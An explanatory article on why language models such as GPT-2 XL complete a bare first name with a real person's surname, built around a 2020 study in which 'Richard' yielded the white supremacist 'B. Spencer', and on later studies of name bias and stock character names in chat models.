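# Language models that complete a first name with a real person's full name, including a white supremacist's

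## How a language model comes to write a person's name

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 XL the single word "Richard", and it continued with "B. Spencer".

Richard B. Spencer is a white supremacist and a leader of the American alt-right, according to *Richard Spencer*, an entry in the online glossary of the ADL, an anti-extremism group. He ran the National Policy Institute, a white supremacist organisation, became prominent around the 2016 US election, and helped lead the 2017 Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia (Southern Poverty Law Center, 2021).

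### Choosing the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary in the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. For any text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in that vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

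Here v is the token in question and the sum runs over all tokens u. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability that it continues "Richard" with "B. Spencer" is therefore the probability of "B" after "Richard", times that of the full stop after "Richard B", times that of "Spencer" after "Richard B."

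The network compresses the text so far into a list of numbers (a vector) and stores another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is larger when they point in similar directions. Training adjusts the model's numbers, often billions of them, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. Texts with similar continuations end up with similar vectors, so the model can apply a pattern from one sentence to sentences that no one has written before.

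An invented name shows how this works. Suppose a thousand people have the first name Orvane. Orvane Quist is a cabinet minister, Orvane Pell is a goalkeeper, and Orvane Tarrow is a baker who once won a regional prize. The other 997 appear in almost no text at all. A model trained on that country's web pages might give these made-up probabilities, if only the three surnames were possible:

| Text so far | Quist | Pell | Tarrow |
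|---|---|---|---|
| "Orvane" | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| "The prime minister dismissed Orvane" | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| "A late save by Orvane" | 4% | 93% | 3% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the prompt (the text that the user supplies) differs. A few words about football are enough to make the model name the goalkeeper instead of the minister. A first name alone provides no such context, so the completion depends on which links were strongest in the training text.

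To produce output, the program needs a rule for choosing a token from the table of probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Given "Orvane" a hundred times, it writes "Quist" every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a hundred runs give about fifty Quists, forty Pells and ten Tarrows.

Most systems that sample also have a setting called temperature. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that the program divides every score by a number T before it computes the probabilities. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the Orvane figures stay as they are. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 60%, 38% and 2%, and at T = 0.1 Quist has 90% and Tarrow has almost nothing. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *On Applications of Natural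 Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature does not change the learned distribution. It affects how often the program picks something other than the most probable option.

Greedy decoding is convenient for experiments, but its output is easy to over-interpret because it shows only which token was most probable, not how probable it was. A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, including commas, verbs and other ways to continue a sentence after a name, so even the most probable token can have a low probability. After "Richard", the most probable token was "B", at 2.1%. Plain sampling would produce it about once in fifty runs.

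Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable full name. Suppose that after "Orvane", the next word is "Pell" with a probability of 3% and the initial "K" with a probability of 4%, and that "Quist" follows "K." half the time. Greedy decoding then writes "Orvane K. Quist", which has a probability of about 2%, rather than "Orvane Pell", which has a probability of 3%. The initial is more probable than "Pell" because it combines the probabilities of everyone who shares it. The "B" after "Richard" combines the probabilities of different people in the same way, and the model selects one of them only at a later step.

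The same prompt should always give the same greedy output, but hosted models vary even at temperature 0, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report a test in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. After engineers made the hardware add its numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 were identical. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the sum slightly and swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced diverging answers to such swaps at the top of the ranking and found that more precise arithmetic almost removed them. Near-ties are likely after a bare first name, since many surnames have small probabilities there.

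### Base models and chat models

GPT-2 XL is a base model, which means its developers trained it only to continue text. The assistants most people use today are chat models. Developers make these by training a base model further to answer users and follow rules of conduct, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the training.

Base models and chat models both produce text one token at a time, but they are given different text to continue. Chat software places the user's words inside markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so a chat model receives a conversation in which someone has typed "Richard" and a reply is due, rather than the name alone. A probable reply is a greeting or a question about which Richard the user means. The further training that produces a chat model can leave any link between "Richard" and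 a surname in place, while making that link determine the next token less often.

Post-training can also slant a model's answers. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), developers often base it on North American norms, which will probably push answers further towards a US-centred view of the world. If a first name is used in many countries, this slant could affect which person the model names first.

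Chat products usually sample, which means they choose each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Two users who ask the same question about a person may therefore get different answers.

### Whom people write about

A language model's training reflects how much text there is about people, not how many people there are, and the two differ widely. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to the discrepancy between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Motorcycles crashed 101,474 times in the United States in 2006 and aeroplanes 83 times, yet the web text had more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. Writers leave out what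 readers already know and dwell on what interests them.

The same paper includes an anecdote about Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common-sense knowledge. Cyc once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from earlier times in its records were famous ones.

US news coverage in 2018 mentioned Donald Trump 2,844,894 times, according to the count that Shwartz and colleagues used to select their names. That is more than twice the number of American boys named Donald born between 1925 and 2024 (1,275,459, according to the Social Security Administration's *Top Names Over the Last 100 Years*). Richard is a more common name, with 2,387,091 births, but the Richard on the news list, Richard Nixon, had 55,911 mentions, about a fiftieth of Trump's. No single Richard dominated the news as Trump did, which fits the narrow lead that "B"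 had. News counts are only a stand-in for GPT-2's training text, which came from many kinds of web pages, including news.

News coverage is lopsided well beyond presidents. Van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues (2013), in *Only 15 Minutes?*, counted names in the *New York Times* in five years between 1988 and 2008. In each year, about 60% of the coverage went to 1% of the names. Coverage is even more unequal across the whole population, because the count leaves out people who never appeared in the paper. Famous people also tend to stay in the news. In a much larger set of newspapers, among names with at least 100 mentions in 2008, 96% of the coverage went to names that had already been in the news three years before. Text gathered over several years therefore contains many mentions of the same few people. Articles that condemn someone add to these mentions just as articles that praise him do.

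Language also affects which names a model is likely to write. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* reports that English made up 42.08% of a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while Russian, the next most common language, made up 6.48%. A model is therefore much more likely to write the name of someone famous among English speakers than that of someone equally famous among Hungarian speakers.

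Collecting more text may not even this out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine images and text, and the details that people leave out of captions, such as counts and positions. Larger models and more data did not by default produce the missing skills, because people leave out the same details no matter how many captions are collected. Captions written to special instructions did help. Kamath and colleagues did not test names, but the same reasoning applies, since a web archive ten times the size would still contain very little about the baker.

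*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) measured how strongly an imbalance in training text sways a model's output, using the colours that models attribute to things rather than names. In four models, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap between training frequencies multiplied the odds of a biased colour by between 5.7 and 9.3. But frequency alone predicted individual cases weakly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If names behave similarly, text frequency will explain much of the general tendency but leave many individual completions unexplained.

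### Five routes to a name or a claim

Besides supplying surnames, models write sentences about the people they name, and those sentences can arise in several ways.

| Route | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model reproduces a specific piece of its training text | It writes out Orvane Pell's home address as one web page printed it |
| Association | A learned statistical link, not tied to one document, joins a name to a surname, fact or description | "Quist" follows "Orvane" because thousands of pages contain the pair |
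| Inference | The model guesses a fact from cues such as the name's language, or from population averages | It gives Sweden as the birthplace of a man with a Swedish name, without any text about him |
| Conflation | The model attaches one person's facts to another with the same or a similar name | A dentist named Orvane Pell gets the goalkeeper's career |
| Fabrication | The model makes a statement about a real person that no source supports | It writes that Orvane Tarrow went to prison for fraud, when nobody ever reported a charge |

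These categories can overlap, because memorisation, association and inference describe where the words come from, while conflation and fabrication describe what is wrong with them. For example, a model can memorise the goalkeeper's biography perfectly and attach it to the dentist, which is both memorisation and conflation.

A language model has many opportunities to conflate people, because names do not identify people uniquely. Van de Rijt and colleagues used census data to estimate how many Americans have each of the 100,000 names in their newspaper sample. For 29% of the names, the estimate was more than one. A model can also conflate people whose names are only similar. Robert B. Spencer, the author who founded the blog Jihad Watch, shares a surname and middle initial with Richard B. Spencer, and a sentence that put Robert in charge of the National Policy Institute would conflate the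 two.

Whether a model guessed a claim or memorised it doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since a guess about a Swedish birthplace may be right and a memorised sentence may repeat a newspaper's mistake. The training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to text that occurred and, as Aboulalaâ stresses, contains no term that refers to the world. High probability means that a sentence is typical of the language, whether or not it is correct. To produce anything new, a model must also give some probability to sentences that nobody has written, and a false accusation in the style of a news report can be very typical.

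False statements about the Charlottesville rally can closely resemble true ones. A jury found Spencer and other organisers liable for injuries to counter-protesters, as Mother Jones' *Richard Spencer and Other White Nationalists Found Liable* reported. But James Alex Fields Jr. drove the car that hit the crowd and killed a woman, according to ABC News' *Court orders white nationalists to pay $2M more*. Articles about the rally mention the organisers and the killing together, so a model could learn a strong link between Spencer's name and the car. It could then falsely write that Spencer drove it.

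GPT-2 XL's output "B. Spencer" completes a name but makes no claim about the person, so it contains no fact that the model could have guessed, mixed up or invented. That leaves memorisation and association as possible explanations, and we can't tell which is right from the output alone.

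## The 2020 experiment on first names

Shwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether language models treat first names as interchangeable. They worried that a CV screening program built on a language model might turn down an applicant called Donald because the model had learned from hostile text about Donald Trump. They presented the work in November 2020 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their paper mentions the white supremacist Richard B. Spencer in only one table cell and two sentences.

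The researchers say a model "grounds" a first name when it treats the name alone as a reference to one particular well-known person. Nobody can observe grounding directly, so they used the surname as a sign of it. If a model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.99 after "Donald", it is in effect treating "Donald" as Donald Trump. They describe this measure as a lower bound, because a model can link a name to a person without writing the surname. For example, many articles call Hillary Clinton just "Hillary", so a model trained on them may continue with a verb.

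### Models, names and prompts

The surname test covered eight base models. OpenAI trained the original GPT on fiction and its successor GPT-2, in four sizes, on web pages that included news but not Wikipedia. Transformer-XL was trained on Wikipedia, and two sizes of XLNet were trained mainly on web text.

Shwartz and colleagues took names from the people most discussed in US news in 2018 and from A&E's *Biography* list of the 100 most influential people of the millennium. They kept only people with a simple first name and surname, which excluded Suleiman I and the Beatles. Their published percentages are consistent with 71 people from the news and 64 from the historical list.

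Neither list separates admired people from notorious ones. The historical list includes Adolf Hitler and Joseph Stalin alongside Florence Nightingale, and the news list includes the school shooter Nikolas Cruz. Spencer was on neither list. Completing "Adolf" with "Hitler" scored the same as completing "Albert" with "Einstein", so the test measures how readily a model completes famous names, regardless of why the people are famous.

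Each first name went into four prompts, always as the last word:

- **Minimal:** the name and nothing else
- **News:** "A new report from CNN says that", then the name
- **History:** "A newly published biography of", then the name
- **Informal:** "I want to introduce you to my best friend,", then the name

The models continued each prompt by greedy decoding. A completion counted as a hit if it gave the listed person's surname, with or without a middle initial. The listed Richard was Nixon, so completing "Richard" with "B. Spencer" counted as a miss. The published rates therefore understate how often the models completed a first name with any famous person's name.

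### How often the first name was enough

These are the hit rates for the news figures, in per cent:

| Model | Main training text | Minimal | News | History | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 small | Web | 22.5 | 63.4 | 50.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | Web | 33.8 | 64.8 | 49.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 large | Web | 43.7 | 66.2 | 47.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Web | 50.7 | 62.0 | 45.1 | 21.1 |
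| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 14.1 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| XLNet-base | Web | 4.2 | 33.8 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| XLNet-large | Web | 11.3 | 40.8 | 23.9 | 9.9 |

GPT-2 XL completed the names of 36 of the 71 news figures from the first name alone. The prompt about CNN raised that to 44, which is reasonable because a CNN report is probably about someone in the news. The informal prompt is more telling, because the model still supplied the famous surname for 15 of the 71, even though a best friend is very unlikely to be a senator.

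The pattern was different for historical figures. GPT-2 XL completed 28.1% of their names from the first name alone and 60.9% after the biography prompt. The Wikipedia-trained Transformer-XL did better than GPT-2 XL with no context, completing 35.9%. The informal "best friend" prompt made no real difference to Transformer-XL, which still completed 37.5% of the names as the historical figure's.

Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the type of training text explains at least part of the variation between models. The best evidence is the contrast between the original GPT and GPT-2 small, which are about the same size (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts*). GPT, trained on fiction, completed none of the news figures' names from a bare first name, while GPT-2 small, trained on web pages, completed 22.5%. But web text can't be the only factor, because XLNet-large was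 also trained mainly on web text and completed only 11.3%. The models also differ in design.

GPT did have links between some first names and famous surnames, because it completed 39.1% of the historical figures' names after the biography prompt. Its 0% result means only that a bare first name was not enough to bring out those links.

All four GPT-2 models learned from the same kind of web text, and the rate at which they completed a first name alone with the person's surname rose steadily with model size, from 22.5% to 50.7%. With the news prompt, their rates were nearly the same. The small model seems to have already learned most of these surnames, and the larger models were more likely to produce them without context. Testing two or three more sizes would be necessary to be confident of that. Greedy decoding also exaggerates small shifts, because a surname that moves from second most likely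 to most likely changes the result from a miss to a hit.

### Richard, Robert and Donald

Shwartz and colleagues also published the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to its most likely next token for eight first names. In this table, square brackets hold the tokens that greedy decoding added next, and a dash means the most likely token was not a surname. The rank is the name's position among common American first names in the 1990 census.

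| First name (listed person) | Minimal | Informal | History | News | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald (Trump) | Trump 70.8% | Trump 34.1% | Trump 93.2% | Trump 99.0% | 15 |
| Hillary (Clinton) | Clinton 80.9% | Clinton 46.5% | Clinton 82.9% | Clinton 91.6% | 788 |
| Bernie (Sanders) | Sanders 66.8% | Sanders 24.9% | Sanders 84.8% | Sanders 95.9% | 757 |
| Marco (Rubio) | Rubio 15.2% | – | Polo 68.4% | Rubio 98.1% | 363 |
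| Benjamin (Netanyahu) | Netanyahu 10.8% | – | Franklin 61.3% | Netanyahu 78.9% | 66 |
| Elizabeth (Warren) | – | – | Taylor 17.1% | Warren 90.1% | 5 |
| Robert (Mueller) | B[. Reich] 2.1% | – | F[. Kennedy] 13.5% | Mueller 82.2% | 3 |
| Richard (Nixon) | B[. Spencer] 2.1% | – | Nixon 76.8% | Nixon 17.3% | 7 |

The model completed both "Donald" and "Richard" with a famous person's full name, but with very different probabilities. It put more than two thirds of its probability on a single surname after "Donald", but only 2.1% on the token "B" after "Richard".

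Greedy decoding hides this difference. With plain sampling, someone would need 142 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing "B" at least once, and the full name is probably rarer, since other people share the initial. Shwartz and colleagues do not give the probability of "Spencer" after "Richard B." If it were 30%, for example, the full name would appear about once in 160 tries.

"Robert" led to Robert B. Reich, a former US labor secretary and economic commentator, through the same initial and at the same 2.1% as "Richard" led to a white supremacist. Robert Mueller had almost six times as many news mentions in 2018 as Richard Nixon but was still not the top completion, although the CNN prompt produced his name at 82.2%. Robert and Richard are both very common names, so a shared initial can be more likely than any one surname, as "K." was in the Orvane example. Nothing in these two results suggests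 that the model favours extremists.

"Donald", "Hillary" and "Bernie" easily meet the standard for grounding that Shwartz and colleagues set out at the start, a *high* probability on one person's surname, but "Richard" does not. They nevertheless count it when they write that the bare name produced a prominent person's surname in all cases but "Elizabeth". It would be fairer to say that Spencer was the most probable surname in a nearly flat distribution. With the CNN prompt and the biography prompt, the same model completed "Richard" with Nixon instead.

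Another result from the same model helps put the 2.1% in proportion. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023), a study of how programs should choose among improbable tokens, reports GPT-2 XL's probabilities for a few short prompts. After "My name is", the top token was "David", at 1.1%. Greedy decoding would write "My name is David" every time, but that repetition would not be evidence that the model assigns the name a high probability.

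Finlayson and colleagues also tried "Donald", and got "Trump" at 94% instead of 70.8%. The actor Donald Glover got 0.6%. The "Trump" figures probably differ because Finlayson and colleagues put a special marker before the name to show GPT-2 where a new document starts. Shwartz and colleagues do not mention using one. If such a small change in set-up can move "Trump" by 23 percentage points, it could easily reorder tokens with probabilities around 2%, so "Richard" with the marker might lead to someone else. Finlayson and colleagues did not publish a result for "Richard".

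In Finlayson and colleagues' figures, the model gave "Swift" a probability of 43% after "Taylor", but it also gave 0.22% to the fragment "Sw", slightly more than to the real surnames "Miller" and "Wilson". They think "Sw" scores well because its vector points in much the same direction as the one for "Swift". A low-ranked token's probability can therefore come from its resemblance to another token rather than from how often people wrote it after the name. This explanation is less likely for the "B" after "Richard", which had a probability of 2.1%, about ten times that of "Sw", but the order of weak candidates is still a poor guide to who appears most in the training text.

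The Spencer completion is a single output from one model for one of four English prompts, and it is not a claim about anyone named Richard.

### Texts that begin with "Donald is a"

Besides checking for surnames, Shwartz and colleagues tested whether a famous person's story affects what the model writes about a Donald or Hillary who is supposed to be unknown.

The researchers gave each model prompts such as "Donald is a", using the 100 most frequent male and female first names in the United States plus the first names from the news list. For every name they generated 50 continuations of 150 tokens. This time they used nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability. They then removed the name from the texts and trained a simple classifier to distinguish, for example, the Donald texts from the Kevin texts by their words.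 They compared men's names only with men's and women's only with women's, so that the classifier could not rely on gender.

The score for each name is an average F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Two equal sets of indistinguishable texts would score about 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the average over all names was 0.549, so most names had little effect on the texts. A few had a very clear effect, with scores of 0.966 for Bernie, 0.922 for Donald, 0.869 for Hillary and 0.832 for Barack. Virginia was next, presumably because it is also a state, and the top ten included Irma, also the name of a hurricane widely in the news. The classifier evidently picks up on anything famous that shares the name.

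The sentiment results were harder to interpret, because a name can score as negative without a politician being the cause. An automatic analyser rated how negative each continuation was. For GPT-2 XL, the average name scored 0.331 and Donald scored 0.546, nearly three standard deviations higher. But the most negative name was Alice, at 0.620, and no Alice was on the news list. The fiction-trained GPT wrote negative text whatever the name, with an average score of 0.687. Bernie was still among its ten most negative names, although this model had not completed any news figure's name from the first name alone.

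Shwartz and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with shorter texts, longer texts and a different sampling rule, and they call the results highly consistent. First names from the news do keep appearing, but the individual names are less consistent. Donald drops out of GPT-2 XL's ten most negative names when the texts are 75 tokens long, and Alice drops out when they are 300. Only Hillary and Jerry stay on the list in every version of the test.

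For GPT-2 XL, Richard is not among the ten most recognisable names or the ten most negative ones, whatever the length of the texts or the sampling rule. If the link to Spencer had strongly affected what the model wrote about a man called Richard, the name should have appeared in these lists. A weaker effect could still have been missed, since Shwartz and colleagues published only the top ten.

Unlike the surname test, these continuations did make claims about people, and some of the claims were false. One of GPT-2 small's continuations of "Donald is a" included the claim that "Hillary Clinton appointees" had replaced four of the Supreme Court's nine judges. Clinton was never president and appointed none of them. From a first name and two other words, the model produced the name of a real politician and then a false claim about her. Completing "Richard" with a surname involves only the first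 of these steps.

### Answers that change when the names change

The worry about CVs concerns systems that companies build from language models, so the last test used models that had been trained further for a specific task. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short templates, each with two people and a question about which of them fits a description. They filled in two names of the same gender, swapped them, and counted how often the model's answer changed when it should not have, which they call a flip.

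In one template, one person is good with technology and another avoids it, and the question is which of them is more likely to run a personal email server. If one of them is called Hillary, a model trained on news about Hillary Clinton's server may choose that person even if the text says she avoids technology.

The models in this test were RoBERTa and XLNet, not GPT-2. Some were trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset in which each answer is a phrase in a given passage. For these models, the choice of names flipped between 7.3% and 15.7% of the answers overall, and between 24.3% and 54.4% in the five most sensitive templates. The rate was only 2.5% for other RoBERTa models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles in which the model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that training on Winogrande, which is full of ordinary names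 that refer to nobody in particular, made the models stop treating names as clues.

Extra training on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset, reduced the effect further:

| RoBERTa-large with training on | Flips, all templates | Flips, five most sensitive templates | Flips for "Hillary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 9.8% | 31.2% | 34.6% |
| RACE, then SQuAD | 7.7% | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Winogrande | 2.5% | 12.7% | 5.4% |
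| RACE, then Winogrande | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The gain for SQuAD was modest, and there was none in the most sensitive templates. The Winogrande model was nearly unaffected. Because the two tasks also differ in format, its lower rate may partly reflect the kind of question as well as the names in the training data. The table is still decent evidence that name grounding in a base model can disappear in a system built from it, depending on what the later training contains.

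### Where GPT-2 got its text

In their conclusion, Shwartz and colleagues single out the Richard completion and call for more research into the sources of the training data. Two months earlier, Gehman and colleagues had published a study of that data to find out why language models produce insults and slurs.

GPT-2's training text contains about eight million documents. OpenAI collected them by following links posted on Reddit, a site of topic forums called subreddits. It blocked a number of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits, but did not record each document's web address. To trace the sources, Gehman and colleagues used an open copy of the dataset, which other researchers had built in the same way from a partly different period and which listed the addresses. At least 2.3 million of GPT-2's documents, about 29%, had a near-identical match in the copy. For those documents, they could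 look up the website and the subreddits where people had shared the link.

At least 63,000 of the shared documents, just under 3% of the overlap, had been posted on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). About 40,000 came from r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. Gehman and colleagues also matched news sites with published reliability ratings and found that at least 12% of the rated documents in the overlap, or 272,000, came from sites with low or mixed reliability. These figures are minimums because most of GPT-2's text lay outside the overlap and the records of subreddits and ratings had gaps.

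They also ran the whole collection through Perspective, an automatic detector of rude or disrespectful language, which marked 4.3% of the documents as toxic. It marked only 2.1% of the open copy, so OpenAI's blocklist had not produced a cleaner dataset. The detector has known faults, including a tendency to mark harmless text as toxic when it mentions minorities.

The model could well have learned Spencer's name from the thousands of pages in its training data that were popular on a white nationalist forum, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A link shared on r/WhiteRights may lead to an ordinary newspaper, so the 4,000 shared documents can't all be assumed to be extremist. The toxicity figures are even less useful here, because a model can learn his name just as well from a sober news report, which isn't toxic. Mainstream coverage of the Charlottesville rally could account for the completion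 without any text from extremist sites.

Gehman and colleagues did not count Spencer's name, and Shwartz and colleagues did not trace it. An easy first step would be to search the open copy of the training data for "Richard B. Spencer" and sort the results by website. A firmer answer would require retraining the model without one group of sources and checking whether "B" still came first.

### First names in later research

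No one seems to have published a repeat of the surname test on a newer base model, so the figures for bare first names come from models released by 2020. Finlayson and colleagues' later measurement again used GPT-2 XL.

Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the original test was also narrow. They tested only English-language models. Their lists lean towards men and towards stereotypically white, Western names, and the rule about name order excluded many Chinese and Korean people. They left open what happens with very uncommon names. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) examined this in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. The rarer a first name was in the training text, the less its internal representation changed from one sentence to another, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.763 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).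 Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models fit rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they occur. Names borne mostly by women and by non-white Americans were rarer. A rare name that entered the training text through one crime story might therefore be hard for a model to separate from the crime, although Wolfe and Caliskan did not test such cases.

Most recent studies of first names measure something other than surnames. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models fill a blank with one of two first names, to see which ages, genders and races their choices favor. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) looked at how models break names into tokens. Of nearly half a million American first names, only 4,052 are a single token in all twelve vocabularies it examined. "Emily" can be one token where "Emilee"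 is two, and the paper found that such differences correlate with differences in the qualities a model associates with otherwise similar names. This complicates any comparison between a common name and a rare one, including those made in 2020.

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) comes closest to testing the original worry about CVs. Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with 995 public figures. Each model read a short note about an ordinary person and had to label their occupation, age and country from the note alone. The person had either a public figure's exact name or a control name, such as one with the same first name and a different surname.

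When the note contained no relevant facts, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation for 17.0% of the celebrities' exact full names, but for none of the names that shared only the first name. The other two models never filled it in. Wang and Song then had the models rate job applicants for leadership on a scale from 1 to 10, using profiles that listed little more than hobbies. A celebrity's full name raised the rating by 0.28 points with Gemini and 0.22 with GPT-5.6 Luna, though the second result was not statistically reliable on names they had held back. Sharing only a celebrity's first name made no reliable difference in any model.

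On this evidence, these three models pose little risk to an applicant called Donald Miller, at least when instructed to stick to the text. However, every applicant in the study had a surname, so Wang and Song's results don't show whom the models would name if given only "Donald".

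## The names that newer models choose

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let chat models pick names freely, mostly for characters in fiction. The models rarely chose famous people's names and instead repeated a few stock names.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. They sent each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%, and about half of the stories had a lighthouse.

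A narrower request can produce even less variety. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a software developer in a novel and got "Marcus Chen" every time. All hundred requests for a woman living in York produced the name Eleanor. The request for the protagonist's husband twice produced "Richard" with no surname.

Some famous names still appeared. Four of the hundred men living in York were called Thomas Fairfax, like the English Civil War general from Yorkshire, although it is unclear from the output whether the general influenced the choice.

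Part of the change since GPT-2 comes from the task. GPT-2 XL continued web-style text, where a famous surname often follows a first name. "Donald Trump" would be a poor answer to someone who asks a chat model for an invented character. Chat models have also had further training, which can narrow their choices. These studies can't separate the two causes because they did not give the same request to both a base model and the chat model built from it.

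### Where the stock names come from

The amount of text about a person helped to explain GPT-2's completions, but it doesn't explain Elias. Hamilton and Mimno compared the generated stories with novels and with the training data of OLMo 3, which its developers have made public:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four chat models | 2,428 |
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
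| Fiction in OLMo 3's web text | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |

Even the post-training data, which is used to turn a base model into a chat model, had few such stories. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated ones, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse". The share was 3.0% in the example answers that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in the data used to train it on which of two answers people prefer, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Preference training may therefore have amplified a small number of stories.

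Hamilton and Mimno speculate about the reason for this but did not test it. Many of the other post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult material, and models may learn to avoid both, which would leave stories about harmless lighthouse keepers.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) offers another explanation, based on earlier research. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes a model towards typical answers. This could explain why models repeat themselves, but not why they settle on Elias rather than John. The paper also describes the 3,053 stories as the traced source of the pattern, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. One test would be to retrain OLMo 3 without those stories and see whether the name Elias disappears.

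### What happens when the common names are banned

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested ways to make names more varied, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random have the same name:

SR = Σ c(i) × (c(i) − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

Here N is the number of characters and c(i) is how many of them have name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, SR is 12/90, or about 13%.

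The popularity of these names among real people does not explain why the models repeat them. In French, for example, 16.6% of the generated characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the civil registry.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20. Two stronger methods had clear effects:

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | English-language characters with a real first name |
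|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52.2% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Rejection of any name already in heavy use | 0.4% | 43.7% |

Under the ban, the models started to repeat other names. Gemma 3 used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of Gemma that had already been trained to avoid stock phrases used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another bulge. Total repetition still fell by more than three quarters. The ban's bigger drawback was that the models began using invented names.

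Forbidding a list of names in the prompt had the opposite of the intended effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The model normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but with the list it named them far more often, calling 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

The most effective method has the model write the story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names. A program counts the names used earlier and rejects any set that contains an overused one. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which cut repetition by 89% even without the count. The full method uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as writing an ordinary story.

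Banning particular names doesn't change how the model ranks the others. If a developer blocked "Spencer" after "Richard", the model would produce another continuation, which could name another real Richard.

### Invented experts with real namesakes

Stock names also turn up outside fiction. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each type of request. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in two thirds of its answers about a single expert. When asked for a pair, it named her with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert, and often added Lena Petrova when asked for two. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, but didn't regularly pair her with any other name.

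The name Elena Vasquez became much less common in later Claude models, falling to 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is only two answers from 30 prompts. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by the developer, but their tests can't establish that, because a change in training data could have had the same effect.

They then looked for the names in academic publishing. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, they found 1,655 records of papers attributed to two journals that do not exist. Nearly all of the records were created in March and April 2026 but listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023.

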